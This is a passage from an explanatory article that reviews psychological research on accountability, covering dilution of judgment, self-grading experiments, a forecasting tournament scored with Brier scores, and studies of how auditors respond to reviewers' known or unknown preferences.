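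Accountable students reported less confidence, by about a third of a point. They may have been answering cautiously, or they may have felt less sure because they had thought of more things that could go wrong.

### Is dilution really an error?

Robert did not exist, so nobody can say which students predicted his grades best. The experiment shows that people were inconsistent, because useless facts changed their forecasts, but it doesn't show that the changed forecasts were less accurate. People often make forecasts that are too extreme for their evidence, and a student's weekly hours may predict his grades less well than most people suppose. In the invented example, suppose the true chance of high grades after 31 hours is 60 per cent, not 80. The forecaster who averages in the tennis and arrives at 65 has reasoned badly but is closer to the truth than a forecast of 80 would be. For this reason,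 Ruscio (2000), in *The Role of Complex Thought in Clinical Prediction*, expected a moderate amount of dilution to improve accuracy.

Tetlock and Boettger raised another objection to their own work. People in conversation assume that what they are told is relevant, so a student who reads that Robert plays tennis can reasonably suppose that the experimenter included the fact for a reason. On this view, the students trusted the experimenter too much, though such trust is sensible almost everywhere outside a laboratory. The accountable students had even more reason to treat every detail as relevant, since they expected an interview about what information they had used, and they may have prepared for it by using everything they were given.

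The objection has some merit, but the effect can still do harm. A reviewer reading a supplier's bid also assumes that its contents are there for a reason, but the supplier may have included them to impress her.

### Predictions that experimenters could check

In his own experiment, Ruscio gave 112 undergraduates real psychological test scores from 100 men, collected for a study at a Boston veterans' hospital, and asked them to predict how antisocial each man was on a scale from 0 to 19. Half of the students expected to justify their strategy afterwards in a taped discussion with other participants, a procedure he copied from Tetlock's studies. Every student saw two test scores that were moderately good predictors. Some also saw two more good predictors, and others saw three or six weak ones. Unlike Tetlock and Boettger, Ruscio told the students which predictors were weak.

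Accountability made no difference to accuracy, but it sometimes improved the students' sense of their own accuracy. Ruscio asked them to put a range around each prediction that would contain the man's real score three times in four. The students as a whole made these ranges too narrow, and accountability brought them closer to the target under certain arrangements of the predictors. The study therefore reproduced Tetlock and Kim's result on confidence, at least partly, but not their result on accuracy.

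Ruscio's correlations help explain the second half of that. Even with the best possible weights, the two good predictors together account for only about a fifth of the variation in the men's antisocial behaviour, and students could not have predicted the rest however hard they thought. The weak predictors were also misleading in a way that takes statistics, not just effort, to discover. Men who scored high on depression were slightly more antisocial, so a conscientious student would raise the forecast slightly for a depressed man. But depressed men also tended to score high on the two good predictors. Once those are in the equation, the best weight for depression is negative, about -0.19 in standardised units, so the student should lower the forecast slightly. The same correlations give a negative weight for each of the six weak predictors when it is added to the two good ones.

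Tetlock and Mellers describe a similar limit on the accuracy of intelligence analysts who judge whether a country is building nuclear weapons. Some countries without a programme look suspicious and some with one look innocent. Where the two kinds of country look alike, no kind of accountability can prevent errors, but it can change which errors an analyst makes. If she expects to answer for missed programmes, she will accuse more innocent countries, and if she expects to answer for false alarms, she will miss more real programmes. Her reports would look quite different in the two cases, but she would be no better at telling the countries apart.

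Having to justify one's reasoning may also have no effect, even on how people approach a task. People can judge a new case by weighing its features according to a rule or by remembering similar cases. In *Justifying the judgment process affects neither judgment accuracy, nor strategy use*, Hoffmann, Gaissmaier and von Helversen tested whether having to explain the process would push people toward rules. They thought this could improve accuracy where a rule works well and reduce it where memory works better. They found no change in strategy or accuracy, although earlier research had found that process accountability improved judgment on a wide range of tasks.

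The most favourable evidence comes from *Accountability and adaptive performance under uncertainty*, a 2017 study of a geopolitical forecasting tournament. The forecasters had ten months and up to 137 questions, and they could revise their answers as events unfolded. Accountable forecasters were more accurate than unaccountable ones, and those who answered for their results did better than those who answered only for their reasoning. Unlike students who expect a single conversation with a stranger, all of the forecasters could learn from their mistakes as questions closed, and those who answered only for their results knew that their evaluators wanted accuracy.

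### Choosing what is easy to defend

When people have to choose between options, rather than make a judgment as in the tasks so far, the need for reasons can cause a different kind of trouble. In 1989 the marketing researcher Itamar Simonson studied two patterns in what people buy. Suppose a shop sells a 200-dollar camera that takes good pictures and a 400-dollar one that takes better ones. If the shop adds a 450-dollar camera whose pictures are no better than the 400-dollar one's, nobody has a reason to buy it, but it draws buyers toward the 400-dollar camera, which is now clearly better than one of the alternatives. This is the attraction effect. If the shop instead adds an excellent camera at 600 dollars, the 400-dollar camera becomes the middle option and also gains buyers. This is the compromise effect.

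Simonson found that both effects tended to be stronger among people who expected to justify their choices to others. Both favor options that a buyer can easily defend, with reasons such as "it beats that one on price and matches it on quality" or "it's a sensible compromise." It is harder to explain accurately how much one values sharper pictures. The choices that showed these effects also tended to be more difficult and elaborate, so a lack of thought does not explain the effects.

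Calling this an error assumes that a person's preference between two cameras should not depend on a third that she will not buy. But a buyer who knows little about cameras might learn something from the range on the shelf, and then switching to the middle option would be reasonable. The attraction effect is harder to excuse, because buyers can learn little about two cameras from seeing an inferior third.

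Simonson and Peter Nye studied accountability and decision errors more generally in 1992. If accountable people pick whatever they expect others to criticise least, accountability should correct a mistake only when the right answer is also easy to defend. Tetlock and Mellers list several cases in which it isn't. People generally prefer a bet with known odds to one with unknown odds, even when they have no reason to think the unknown odds are worse, and accountability strengthens this preference. It can also make wrong reasoning more appealing when it sounds good. Tetlock and Mellers cite a 2003 study by Brad Barber and colleagues, who compared investment clubs with people who invested alone. Club members have to persuade one another, and the clubs leaned more heavily toward shares that came with a good story, such as those of widely admired companies, but the good stories did not bring better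 returns.

### A rule for telling the cases apart

In 1999, Jennifer Lerner and Tetlock reviewed the literature and proposed a rule for which biases accountability would reduce, leave alone or amplify. Their 2003 chapter, *Bridging Individual, Interpersonal, and Institutional Approaches to Judgment and Decision Making*, is built around the same three outcomes.

According to the 1999 review, accountability reduces a bias when people fall into it by paying too little critical attention and can overcome it by attending more closely to the facts in front of them. It has no effect when the right answer requires special training. For example, someone who has never learned how to combine a test result with the rarity of a disease will not work out the method just because a stranger is going to question her. Accountability amplifies a bias when people use information that should not count but isn't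 obviously irrelevant, or when the option that seems easiest to justify is the biased one.

Most of the experiments fit this explanation. In the murder trial, the assigned essay and the personality test, inattention led to errors, and noticing that an essay had been assigned took no statistical training. Robert's tennis should not have affected the judgment, but it was plausible enough that a determined student could find a use for it. The 400-dollar camera was easy to justify choosing. Ruscio's accuracy result also fits, since he told students which predictors were weak, and combining the predictors properly would have required a regression.

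This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because Lerner and Tetlock already knew most of these studies when they wrote the rule. A fairer test would use a result they could not have known, such as the finding by Hoffmann and colleagues. The rule fits that finding only if inattention was not what limited people on the task. That may well be true, but anyone who can assume it after seeing the result can make the rule fit almost anything. A better test would be a prediction that Tetlock and Boettger made but did not test. They expected dilution to disappear if the added facts were so absurd that nobody could connect them to the question, such as a report of methane storms on Jupiter in a file about Robert's grades. The rule implies the same thing, because people would see at once that such facts should not count.

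Tetlock told Government Executive that most forms of accountability do not improve judgment and choice, and the rule explains why someone setting up a review might struggle to know whether hers will. Accountability would help the reviewer of the supplier's bid if her weakness is to stop reading after a strong opening page. But if the bid is padded with awards, client logos and a history of the firm, the same accountability could lead her to give weight to all of it. To predict which will happen, her manager would need to know in advance which parts of the file are worthless, which is much of what the manager wanted the reviewer to find out.

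## Why does an unknown audience make people think, and when does it fail to?

A manager who wants a careful review of a supplier's bid can put the reviewer's name on the report, call a meeting to discuss it and keep her own opinion to herself. Accountability to an unknown audience normally combines all three, so an experiment that compares it with complete privacy can't show which part makes people more self-critical. Sedikides and colleagues tried to separate the effects of the three in four experiments in which students graded their own essays.

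### Names, reasons and judgment

People tend to rate their own work generously, so the experimenters wanted to know whether accountable students would be less generous. Existing theory gave no clear prediction. The accountable students expected to defend their grades to Chris Becker, a graduate student with no power over them, so they might ignore the coming conversation. They might raise their grades, because people often assume that others share their good opinion of themselves. Or they might think of objections in advance and lower their grades. In the first experiment, the 41 accountable students gave themselves an average of 6.31 on a nine-point scale, and the 36 anonymous students averaged 6.82. This difference is right at the conventional threshold for statistical significance.

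The accountable students also had a particular, highly qualified reader in mind, while the others pictured unnamed researchers somewhere else. So in the second experiment, all 82 students learned that Becker would see their grades, but only half had to defend them. Half of each group read that Becker was a star doctoral student, and the other half read that Becker was a high school senior who played sports and hoped to go to college. Accountable students again graded themselves lower than the others did (7.71 against 9.43, now on an eleven-point scale). Students also graded themselves lower when the reader was an expert (8.25 against 8.93), whether or not they had to defend their grades.

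In the third experiment, 150 students graded themselves. A third expected to defend their grades to Becker under their own names, a third expected to defend them in anonymous writing that Becker would scrutinise, and a third did not have to defend them. The groups' average grades were 7.21, 7.94 and 8.27 respectively. The named students graded themselves lower than both other groups, which did not differ reliably from each other. Sedikides and colleagues concluded that accountability lowers self-grades because other people can connect the grades to the person who gave them.

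But the anonymous students differed from the named ones in other ways. They expected to write their defence, so nobody could interrupt with a follow-up question. Of the 49 anonymous students who had to defend their grades, 21 wrongly said that they would not have to, compared with 5 of 45 named students. Some of the missing effect may therefore come from weaker accountability rather than anonymity itself. The differences in grades remained after a statistical adjustment for these answers, but a yes-or-no question is a crude measure of how accountable someone feels.

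In the last experiment, with 115 students, some read that Becker was known for being judgmental, would evaluate every sentence and would record impressions in a notebook. Others read that Becker was relaxed and would avoid forming any impression. Students who had to defend their grades gave themselves an average of 6.37 when they expected the judgmental Becker and 7.78 when they expected the relaxed one. Students who didn't have to defend their grades averaged 7.79, so giving reasons to someone who would not judge them seems to have made no difference.

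Sedikides and colleagues proposed that people who expect judgment turn their attention to themselves, notice their weaknesses and rate themselves lower. Students who expected the judgmental Becker reported thinking more about their weaknesses as writers, at 4.47 against 3.65 on a seven-point scale. But they answered this question after grading, so giving themselves low grades may have made them think of their weaknesses. The judgmental Becker also had no reliably smaller effect on this measure among students who had nothing to defend, yet those students gave themselves grades averaging 8.08. The original paper treats this mechanism as one of several, and *How does accountability reduce self-enhancement?* (Sedikides and Herbst, 2002) reports a further experiment that supports it.

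The last experiment has another problem. Students who heard that their reader was harsh knew something about what that reader would think. They may have marked themselves down to agree with the reader in advance, which is the shortcut that an unknown audience is supposed to block. The essays also had no correct grade, so a lower grade was not necessarily more accurate. Sedikides and colleagues acknowledge that they can't tell whether students thought less of their essays or only wanted to avoid looking boastful.

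Accountability lowered grades by about 0.45, 2.1, 0.64 and 0.40 standard deviations in the four experiments, as calculated from the reported test statistics. The second effect is extremely large for social psychology, and nothing obvious in the design explains it, so the other three are a better guide to the effect's size.

### Fear, argument and the missing shortcut

People who answer to an unknown audience might think harder because they fear looking foolish, because they are preparing for an argument, or because they don't know the audience's views and so can't simply agree with them.

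The first idea goes back at least to Lerner and Tetlock's 1999 review, which, according to *An accountability account* (Hall, Frink and Buckley, 2015), explains the extra thought by people's wish not to appear foolish or incompetent. The essay experiments fit this, since students graded their own essays lower only when they expected someone to judge them by name. Fear as an emotion fits the results less well. In the third experiment, the named students reported feeling about as nervous and tense as the students with nothing to defend (2.66 against 2.49), although they graded themselves a full point lower. Nervousness also did not explain the complex thoughts that Tetlock and colleagues found in 1989. How people avoid embarrassment depends on the situation, and the reviewer whose boss loves the bid can do it by praising the bid.

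Preparing for an argument better explains what people think of. Someone who expects a debate has to imagine what the other person will say. That is probably why mostly liberal students listed points from both sides when they expected a conservative partner. But debaters also gather arguments for their own side, so preparation could just as easily make thinking one-sided. People don't need to expect an argument, either. Expecting only an interview still made students in the dilution experiment think in more complex ways about irrelevant facts. The essay students who expected a relaxed Becker also had reasons to prepare, but they graded themselves like everyone else.

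The best evidence that people think harder when they can't simply agree with their audience comes from the 1989 experiment, where students' thoughts were more complex when they didn't know their partner's views than when they did. But not knowing the audience's views can't be enough on its own. None of the essay students knew what Becker thought of their work, yet their grades changed with anonymity and with Becker's manner. And among students who wrote down their thoughts before rating the policies, those with no audience wrote the simplest ones, although they had nobody to agree with.

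The experiments fit the social contingency model, in which the effect occurs only when people want approval and have no easy way to win it. Anticipating an argument then directs their effort toward looking for objections, because that would help. This account combines experiments that measured different things. Tetlock and colleagues varied what students knew about the partner and scored their thinking, while Sedikides and colleagues varied how much students expected judgment and recorded only grades. An experiment that varied both and scored the thinking would test this account better.

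It is also unclear whether the audience has to be real. Sedikides and colleagues ask whether accountability to an imagined moral authority, or to oneself, would lower self-grades in strictly private conditions, but they did not test this. Hall and colleagues allow that the evaluating audience may include the person being evaluated, although several of the theorists they review use the word "accountability" only when there is an outside audience. They also treat accountability as a state of mind, which fits the third essay experiment, where 16 of the 44 students who had nothing to defend mistakenly said that they would have to defend it.

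### Hearing early and committing late

In Tetlock's experiments with the murder trial, the assigned essay and the personality test, accountability helped only people who learned of it before they saw the evidence. An explanation based on motive fits this result, because people who have already skimmed the evidence can no longer read it for the first time with an objector in mind.

An early announcement is not enough, though, if people commit to a position soon afterwards. In the 1989 experiment, students who rated the policies before writing thought more simply when their partner was unknown, even though they had known about the discussion from the start. For the manager with the supplier's bid, the layout of the review form may matter as much as the date on which she announces the meeting. If the overall rating comes first, reviewers may take a position and then defend it. Sedikides and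 colleagues expected that students who graded essays before learning of the conversation would make excuses for their grades, but they did not test this, because they always announced the conversation first.

If the main trouble is inattentive reading, a reviewer who learns late that she will be held accountable could still recover by rereading the file, provided she has told nobody her verdict. If she has already announced it, rereading may only help her find more reasons for it. In his interview with Beck, Tetlock gives the example of Lyndon Johnson, whose administration hardened its position on the Vietnam War when it had to answer for a policy it was stuck with.

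### Answering for reasoning or for results

In 1996, Karen Siegel-Jacobs and Frank Yates compared process and outcome accountability among people judging the attitudes of others. They argued that answering for results gives people an extra incentive to do well but no guidance on how to do it. They compared this to shouting at a baseball batter to get a hit. *Accountability and adaptive performance under uncertainty*, a 2017 forecasting study by Welton Chang, Tetlock and three colleagues, cites their work as evidence that answering for results dampens complex thinking.

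Most later researchers also doubted that making people answer for results improves their judgment. Chang and colleagues list experiments in which it made people hold on to failing investments, pay less attention or decide less well. But they point out that these were mostly single sessions with stable tasks, in which following a good method reliably gave good answers. They wanted to see what happens over many months, when chance plays a large part and nobody knows the best method in advance.

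Researchers randomly assigned 1,850 volunteers in a forecasting tournament to be held accountable for the accuracy of their forecasts, for their reasoning, or for an equal mixture of the two. Most of the volunteers were highly educated American men, and about two thirds worked in teams. One question was whether North Korea would test a long-range missile before June 2015. Before the tournament, everyone took a 90-minute course that taught forecasting guidelines, such as starting from how often similar events have happened in the past.

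Forecasters who answered for their reasoning received a monthly score out of 100. Half of it came from habits that had gone with accuracy in earlier years, such as revising forecasts often and linking to sources. The other half came from trained forecasters outside the experiment, who rated how useful the written reasons were. Forecasters who answered for accuracy received *Brier scores*. On a yes-or-no question, the score is

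(probability given to "yes" − *y*)² + (probability given to "no" − *n*)²

where *y* is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, and *n* is the reverse. A forecaster who gives an event an 80 per cent chance scores 0.2² + 0.2² = 0.08 if it happens and 0.8² + 0.8² = 1.28 if it does not. Lower scores are better, and someone who always answers 50 per cent scores 0.5.

The table shows how accurate each group was when Chang and colleagues averaged its members' forecasts and scored the average.

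| Recruitment | What forecasters answered for | Average Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Separate | Nothing | 0.41 |
| Separate | Results | 0.28 |
| Main experiment | Reasoning | 0.33 |
| Main experiment | Both | 0.30 |
| Main experiment | Results | 0.28 |
| Main experiment | Results, without the training | 0.27 |

The gap between unaccountable forecasters and those accountable for results is the largest in the table but the hardest to interpret. The unaccountable forecasters came in through press coverage and worked on a separate platform. Chang and colleagues describe their assignment as random in the methods section, but warn in the results that it was not and that the groups were poorly matched. Training can't explain the gap, because untrained forecasters who were accountable for results did as well as trained ones. Feedback might explain it, because the unaccountable forecasters received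 none, while the others saw scores they could learn from whether or not they cared about being accountable.

The comparison between answering for reasoning and answering for results is more trustworthy, since Chang and colleagues randomised it. The difference is 0.05 for group averages and about 0.02 for individuals, and it is not reliable with an alternative measure of accuracy. Individuals in the two groups were about equally accurate on early questions, but those who answered for results were more accurate on later ones. Chang and colleagues had expected answering for reasoning to help at first, because guidelines protect beginners from familiar mistakes.

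One explanation is that people judged on their reasoning stay close to approved practice, while people judged on results try things and drop what fails. That may be right, but the guidelines were not bad advice. Forecasters who reported using them more were more accurate in all three groups, although this may be because diligent people both follow guidelines and forecast well. The forecasters who answered for their reasoning had the most to gain from following the guidelines and still did worse, which suggests that following a good rule for a score is less useful than following it because it helps.

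Forecasters who had to answer for their reasoning did become better at explaining it. Readers changed their own forecasts after 10.6 per cent of the times they saw a comment from this group, compared with 8.2 per cent for comments by forecasters who answered only for results. When readers changed their forecasts, the forecasts improved by about the same amount whichever group the comment came from. A manager who needs colleagues to act on a review might accept a slightly worse judgment in return for more persuasive reasons, but she should not take persuasiveness as a sign that the reviewer is more often right.

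The tournament doesn't test the unknown audience directly. Chang and colleagues describe process accountability as a range, from assembly-line rules that specify each step to laboratory studies in which people know as little as possible about what the audience prefers. They placed their own version in the middle. Forecasters judged on reasoning knew which guidelines their raters had studied, but not the exact formula behind their scores. Forecasters judged on results knew their evaluators wanted accuracy, but they could not look up the answer.

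### An audience that wants the right answer

Knowing what an audience values is different from knowing which answer it favours. The manager can tell her reviewer that she cares about getting the choice of supplier right without revealing what she thinks of the bid. She is still an unknown audience in the relevant sense, but the reviewer has a clear idea of how to please her.

Beck, citing Tetlock's own review, suggested to him that people explore a question more openly when they believe the audience is well informed and interested in accuracy. People have little reason to avoid mistakes if their audience can't recognise them or doesn't mind them. Chang and colleagues imagine forecasters whose audience rewards funny explanations, and expect their comments to do nothing for accuracy. According to Tetlock's review, people who feel that an illegitimate audience is trying to influence them may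 assert their views more strongly or stop trying.

Few of the experiments described here test these conditions separately. The second essay experiment comes closest. Students rated the high school senior's standing as a judge of essays at 2.83 out of 7, against 6.51 for the doctoral student. Accountability to either reader lowered the grades they gave their own essays, and the size of the effect did not reliably differ. This is a problem for the view that people make an effort only for an audience they respect. One possible answer is that modesty takes little effort, and most people would rather not boast even to a teenager, whereas looking for objections takes work they might do only for an expert. Another is that the high school senior lacked expertise but not legitimacy, since the university had given Becker the job of hearing the students' reasons. Sedikides and colleagues cite earlier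 studies in which an audience's perceived legitimacy led to more accurate and complex evaluations, but they did not vary legitimacy themselves.

Quinn and Schlenker asked in 2002 whether the wish to be right could protect people's judgment even when they know what the audience thinks. They used a priming task, which brings an idea to mind without announcing it, to focus participants either on being accurate or on getting along with others. Participants then worked on a business decision and learned that another member of their group favoured a particular solution, which was a poor one. Only some participants expected to explain their decision to this person.

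People in this position ordinarily conform. Quinn and Schlenker predicted that accountable people focused on accuracy would resist, and found that they were more independent and made better decisions than participants in the other conditions. Neither accountability nor a focus on accuracy was enough on its own.

If this result holds, people can think independently even when they know the audience's views. The social contingency model can accommodate this with a small change. People who want approval are tempted to agree with the audience, but agreeing is much less useful to someone who wants to be right, because the audience may be wrong. Not knowing the audience's views would then be one way to keep people from simply agreeing, and caring about the answer would be another. This would matter a great deal in offices, where people usually know what their boss thinks.

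There are reasons to be cautious about this result. The task had better and worse solutions, so participants could discover by working on it that their colleague was mistaken, a check that a student discussing capital punishment doesn't have. Psychologists have also failed to replicate many well-known priming findings, and this one experiment is weak evidence against the other studies here, which found that a known opinion strongly influences people. A manager could try the idea more directly by telling a reviewer that she has a view but will judge the review by its accuracy, though the reviewer may well not believe her.

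### Audiences that disagree

Many people answer to several audiences at once. The reviewer's report might go to a finance director who wants the cheapest bid and an engineer who wants the most reliable one. The reviewer knows both their views, and agreeing with either will annoy the other.

Melanie Green, Penny Visser and Tetlock studied accountability to audiences with conflicting views in 2000. They found that people either worked hard to find a complex compromise that did justice to both sides, or avoided the effort by putting off the decision or leaving it to someone else. The search for a compromise resembles how people respond to an unknown audience, because in both cases they can't simply agree with the audience. But people can still evade a decision when the audience's views are hidden. A reviewer who is allowed to return the file with a request for more information can easily avoid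 offending anyone. A manager who wants a compromise from her should probably also set a deadline and insist on a recommendation.

Sedikides and colleagues also suggest that a student who answers to one admirer and one critic of her essay may not lower the grade she gives it, since she can count on half of the audience to support her. They think the critic would have more influence if he or she had higher status than the admirer. They have not tested either idea in their experiments, but both are easy to recognise in committees, where a member with one reliable ally has less need to examine her own position.

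Conflicting standards may be easier to manage than conflicting people. In the forecasting tournament, one group answered equally for reasoning and results, two demands that could conflict. As individuals, its members were about as accurate as forecasters who answered only for results, and their comments were nearly as persuasive as those of forecasters who answered only for reasoning. Earlier research had suggested that they would concentrate on one demand and neglect the other. However, the two demands did not contradict each other on any particular question, whereas a finance director and an engineer may want opposite verdicts on the same bid.

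Tetlock told Beck that in government the demands can become so numerous that they cause "analysis paralysis". He also thinks that courts and legislatures that second-guess a president should, in principle, make the executive think in more complex ways. Either could happen in the same institution, depending on whether officials can postpone a decision.

### How strong is the evidence on people?

The broadest survey is *Lessons from five decades of experimental and behavioral research on accountability*, which summarises 266 experiments from 211 articles published between 1970 and 2016. It reports that accountability has many desirable effects on how individuals decide and behave, but that these findings do not always carry over to public administration. Utrecht University's *Research resources* page has a searchable database of the experiments.

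The figure of 266 covers experiments on accountability in general, not just tests of the unknown audience. In the review's supplement, Aleksovska et al. (2019) describe a search of five databases for English-language work on accountability and experiments. The studies they list cover bargaining, auditors' judgments, purchases of counterfeit goods and police intervention in riots, and most are not mainly about whether people knew the audience's views. The review also draws mainly on published work, and a reliable effect is easier to publish than a failure to find one. Organising results by theme, as the review does, cannot correct for this. A *meta-analysis*, which pools effect sizes across studies and can look for signs of unpublished null results, would be more informative. In 2017 Chang, Vieider and Tetlock had one in preparation.

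Many of the experiments are also small. Each average came from 20 students in the dilution experiment, about 40 in the 1989 experiment, and 24 to 33 in the last essay experiment. With 40 people in each of two groups, the chance of detecting an effect reaches 80 per cent only if the effect is at least about 0.63 standard deviations. With 20 in each group, the effect must be nearly 0.9. The typical effect in the essay experiments was no larger than about 0.63. When small studies find statistically significant effects, the estimates tend to be too large, because a smaller estimate from the same number of people would not have been significant. The 1989 estimate of an unknown partner's effect on complexity may well be too large for this reason.

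Most participants were undergraduates, many taking part for course credit, and most faced an audience they would never meet again. Employees have reputations to protect and will see the same people next week, but only a minority of the research looks at workplaces. Hall and colleagues found 234 articles on accountability and responsibility at the level of individuals, of which only 57 were empirical studies in organisational contexts published since 1998. They describe the results on important outcomes as mixed. A 1998 review that they cite found fewer than 50 references in the management and psychology literature, and five researchers and their colleagues had produced about half of them, which makes independent replication hard to come by.

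The evidence is uneven. Many researchers in different fields have shown that accountability changes what people report. Several experiments, most of them Tetlock's, support the conditions of timing and prior commitment. The claim that people think in more complex ways when they don't know the audience's views rests mainly on two experiments from one laboratory, and the claims about legitimacy and accuracy goals have even less support.

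The results in Welton Chang's doctoral dissertation, *Accounting For The Situational Context Of Accountability* (2017), are more discouraging than the tournament's. Accountability generally did not improve performance on tasks that involved a lot of chance or had political stakes, and it sometimes made it worse, although certain kinds helped in some settings. Tetlock supervised the dissertation, and its results agree with his view that most forms of accountability don't improve judgment. That view is compatible with the many good effects in the five-decade review, because experimenters choose forms of accountability that they have reason to think will work, while organisations choose them for many other reasons, such as finding someone to blame.

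Tetlock also told Beck that there is a "big gap" between the laboratory and the world, where people influence their audiences as much as their audiences influence them. A student in an experiment who doesn't know the partner's politics has no way of finding out. But politicians spend a great deal of time with pollsters to learn what the public thinks, and a reviewer who wants to know what her manager thinks of the bid can usually ask a colleague.

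## Does the effect hold for auditors, scientific referees and other professional reviewers?

Most of the experiments so far used students who would answer once to a stranger. Auditors are a useful comparison because they answer to someone all the time. An auditor checks whether a company's accounts give a fair picture, and professional standards require a more senior colleague to review the work. Since about 1990, many experimenters have varied what the auditor knows about that colleague.

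### When auditors don't know what the reviewer wants

Bagley's (2007) doctoral thesis at the University of Georgia, *Evaluation Apprehension*, surveys the experiments in which the reviewer's preferences were unknown, and the results are mostly favourable. In a 1992 experiment, auditors who believed that a senior partner would check their work were less willing to accept a questionable accounting treatment. In a 1995 experiment, accountable auditors were better at judging a client's financial health. Auditors who estimated the risk that a client's stock had become obsolete agreed with one another more when they were accountable, even if only to the experimenters. Business students who had to justify their views to professors were less likely to give too much weight to the last evidence they saw.

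Whether accountability helps depends partly on the difficulty of the task. Tan and Kao (1999), whose study Bagley describes, found that accountability had no effect on performance in a simple task about audit procedures. On a hard task, analysing financial ratios, it helped auditors who had both the knowledge and the problem-solving ability the task needed, and also those who had neither. Bagley interprets the second result as effort making up for missing skill. That doesn't fit well with Lerner and Tetlock's rule that accountability can't help people who lack the necessary training, though a determined beginner may be able to partly work out a ratio analysis.

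These studies don't show why the auditors did better, but Turner's (2001) *Accountability Demands and the Auditor's Evidence Search Strategy* offers a clue. Auditors in the study had to assess whether a client's customers were likely to pay what they owed. Some had a reviewer who worried about auditors wasting time on evidence against the client's explanations. Others had one who worried that auditors accept such explanations too readily, and the rest had one who expressed no particular concern. The last group generally behaved as if their reviewer were a sceptic.

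So the auditors seem to have guessed the reviewer's views. In auditing, the safe guess is that the reviewer is sceptical, and an auditor who acts on it will check more evidence and accept fewer dubious accounting treatments. An auditor who looks for objections because she can't tell what the reviewer thinks would do much the same, so either explanation could account for the 1992 result. The two would differ where the safe guess is leniency, such as in a purchasing department where everyone assumes that the boss wants bids approved quickly. There, an employee reviewing bids without instructions might check less if she acted on that guess.

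### When auditors know what the reviewer wants

In Turner's study, auditors whose reviewer wanted them to trust the client examined fewer pieces of evidence than auditors with a sceptical or an unknown reviewer, and they tended to look where the client's explanation pointed them. Auditors who had to choose an action looked at fewer items, and spent less time on each, than auditors who only had to state a belief.

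*The influence of auditors' justification processes on their decisions* (Peecher, 1996) reports an earlier experiment on what auditors conclude. Participants judged how likely it was that a client's explanation accounted for an unexpected rise in income. Peecher encouraged one group to use the client's insights to save time, a second to be objective, and a third to stay sceptical. He also varied whether the client seemed honest. When the client's integrity was high, the first group found the explanation more plausible than the other two groups did. When integrity was low, the sceptical group found it no less plausible than the others did. Peecher's dissertation on the same question, *Consequentiality, justification and auditors' decision processes* (1994), reports one experiment with auditing students and one with auditors who had two to seven years' experience. There too, the effect of the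 reviewer's preferences depended on cues about the client. A reviewer's wish to trust the client seems mainly to let auditors accept the client's explanation when the facts allow it.

Duh, Chang and Chen (2007), in *Accountability, Task Characteristics and Audit Judgments*, tested whether the effect of accountability depends on the kind of work. They gave 136 auditors one of two cases about a maker of computer chips. In the first, the client's profit margin had jumped, and its manager credited a better mix of products and improved technology. In the second, the prices on two of 32 purchase orders did not match the invoices, and the managers said the supplier had raised its prices after the orders went out. Auditors in the accountable group signed their answers and expected to explain them at a meeting a week later. They also read that their manager's evaluation would affect their promotion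 and pay.

Each auditor gave a first judgment, then learned the reviewer's attitude to the client and judged again. This measures conformity better than a comparison between groups because it shows whether the same person's judgment changes. Auditors moved toward the reviewer's preference in the case about profit margins, especially when the reviewer trusted the client, but not in the case about purchase orders. Duh and colleagues attribute the difference to how structured the two tasks are. Auditors have clear guidelines for testing purchasing controls, but an unusual margin has many possible explanations, so they have more room to justify the one the reviewer prefers.

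That is plausible, but the experiment used one case of each kind, and the cases differ in other ways. Anyone can see that two orders in 32 were wrong, whatever the manager thinks. The study also shows how sensitive these experiments are to wording. When Duh and colleagues tried out Peecher's original wording, the auditors didn't notice a reliable difference between the three kinds of reviewer. The researchers had to rewrite the materials twice before participants could tell a trusting manager from a sceptical one. Real managers' attitudes may be easier or harder to recognise than those described in a booklet. Some auditors weren't told their reviewer's preferences, but they served only as a control group, and the reported results on judgments leave them out.

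Auditors also answer to the companies that pay them. In a 1996 experiment by Buchman, Tetlock and Reed, summarised by Duh and colleagues, auditors had to decide whether a client's pending lawsuit called for a "qualified" opinion, which warns readers of the accounts about a problem. Auditors who answered to the client, and knew what it wanted, chose a clean opinion, while those who answered to a partner who favoured a qualified opinion chose a qualified one.

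### Hearing the partner's view early

People read evidence more carefully when they learn early that they must justify their judgment, but less carefully when they learn early what their boss thinks. Wilks (2002) studied the second effect in *Predecisional distortion of evidence as a consequence of real-time audit review*, because audit firms were moving toward reviewing work while it was still under way, so junior auditors heard their seniors' opinions sooner. Participants judged whether a company could stay in business, and learned the partner's view either before or after they evaluated the evidence. Those who learned it beforehand read individual pieces of evidence as more favourable to that view, and their final judgments agreed with it more.

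This answers an objection that applies to most studies of conformity. A partner with twenty years' experience may well be right, so a junior who moves toward her opinion may be learning from her rather than flattering her. Both of Wilks's groups had the partner's opinion by the time they gave a final judgment, so it should have moved them equally if they had only treated it as useful information. The extra agreement came from the order in which they received the information.

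In a second experiment, Wilks asked whether auditors anticipate this effect. They expected subordinates to agree with their supervisors, but they did not expect more agreement when the supervisor gave an opinion early. So a partner who mentions her opinion on the first morning, and hears the same opinion from her subordinate at the end of the week, will probably take it as more independent support than it is.

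The supervisor's perceived expertise also matters. Kim, in *The impact of hierarchical distance on the level of predecisional distortion*, studied auditors at one large international firm in Australia and South Korea, and found that they distorted evidence only toward a superior's view. The South Koreans did this less, although Kim had chosen the country for its stronger respect for hierarchy. Interviews suggested that they might think less of their supervisors' expertise. In a second study, distortion was strongest when the supervisor was clearly an expert and disappeared when there was reason to doubt the supervisor's competence. Kim concludes that this distortion may be less harmful than earlier researchers thought and may even save time. That may be so when the expert is right, but reviews are partly meant to catch the expert's mistakes.

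### How strong the accountability is

DeZoort, Harrison and Taylor (2006), in *Accountability and auditors' materiality judgments*, compared several strengths of accountability. Their auditors judged materiality, meaning how large an error in the accounts has to be before it matters to someone relying on them. Bagley describes anonymity as the weakest level, followed by review, where a superior sees the work and knows whose it is, and then by having to justify the judgment and receiving feedback on it. Auditors who expected to give reasons or receive feedback were more conservative, and differed less from one another, than those who were anonymous or expected only a review.

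Consistency among auditors is valuable in itself, since whether a company's accounts pass should not depend on who audits them. But materiality judgments have no correct answer to check against, and auditors can agree because they have all become more cautious. Caution also costs money, because a lower materiality threshold requires more testing.

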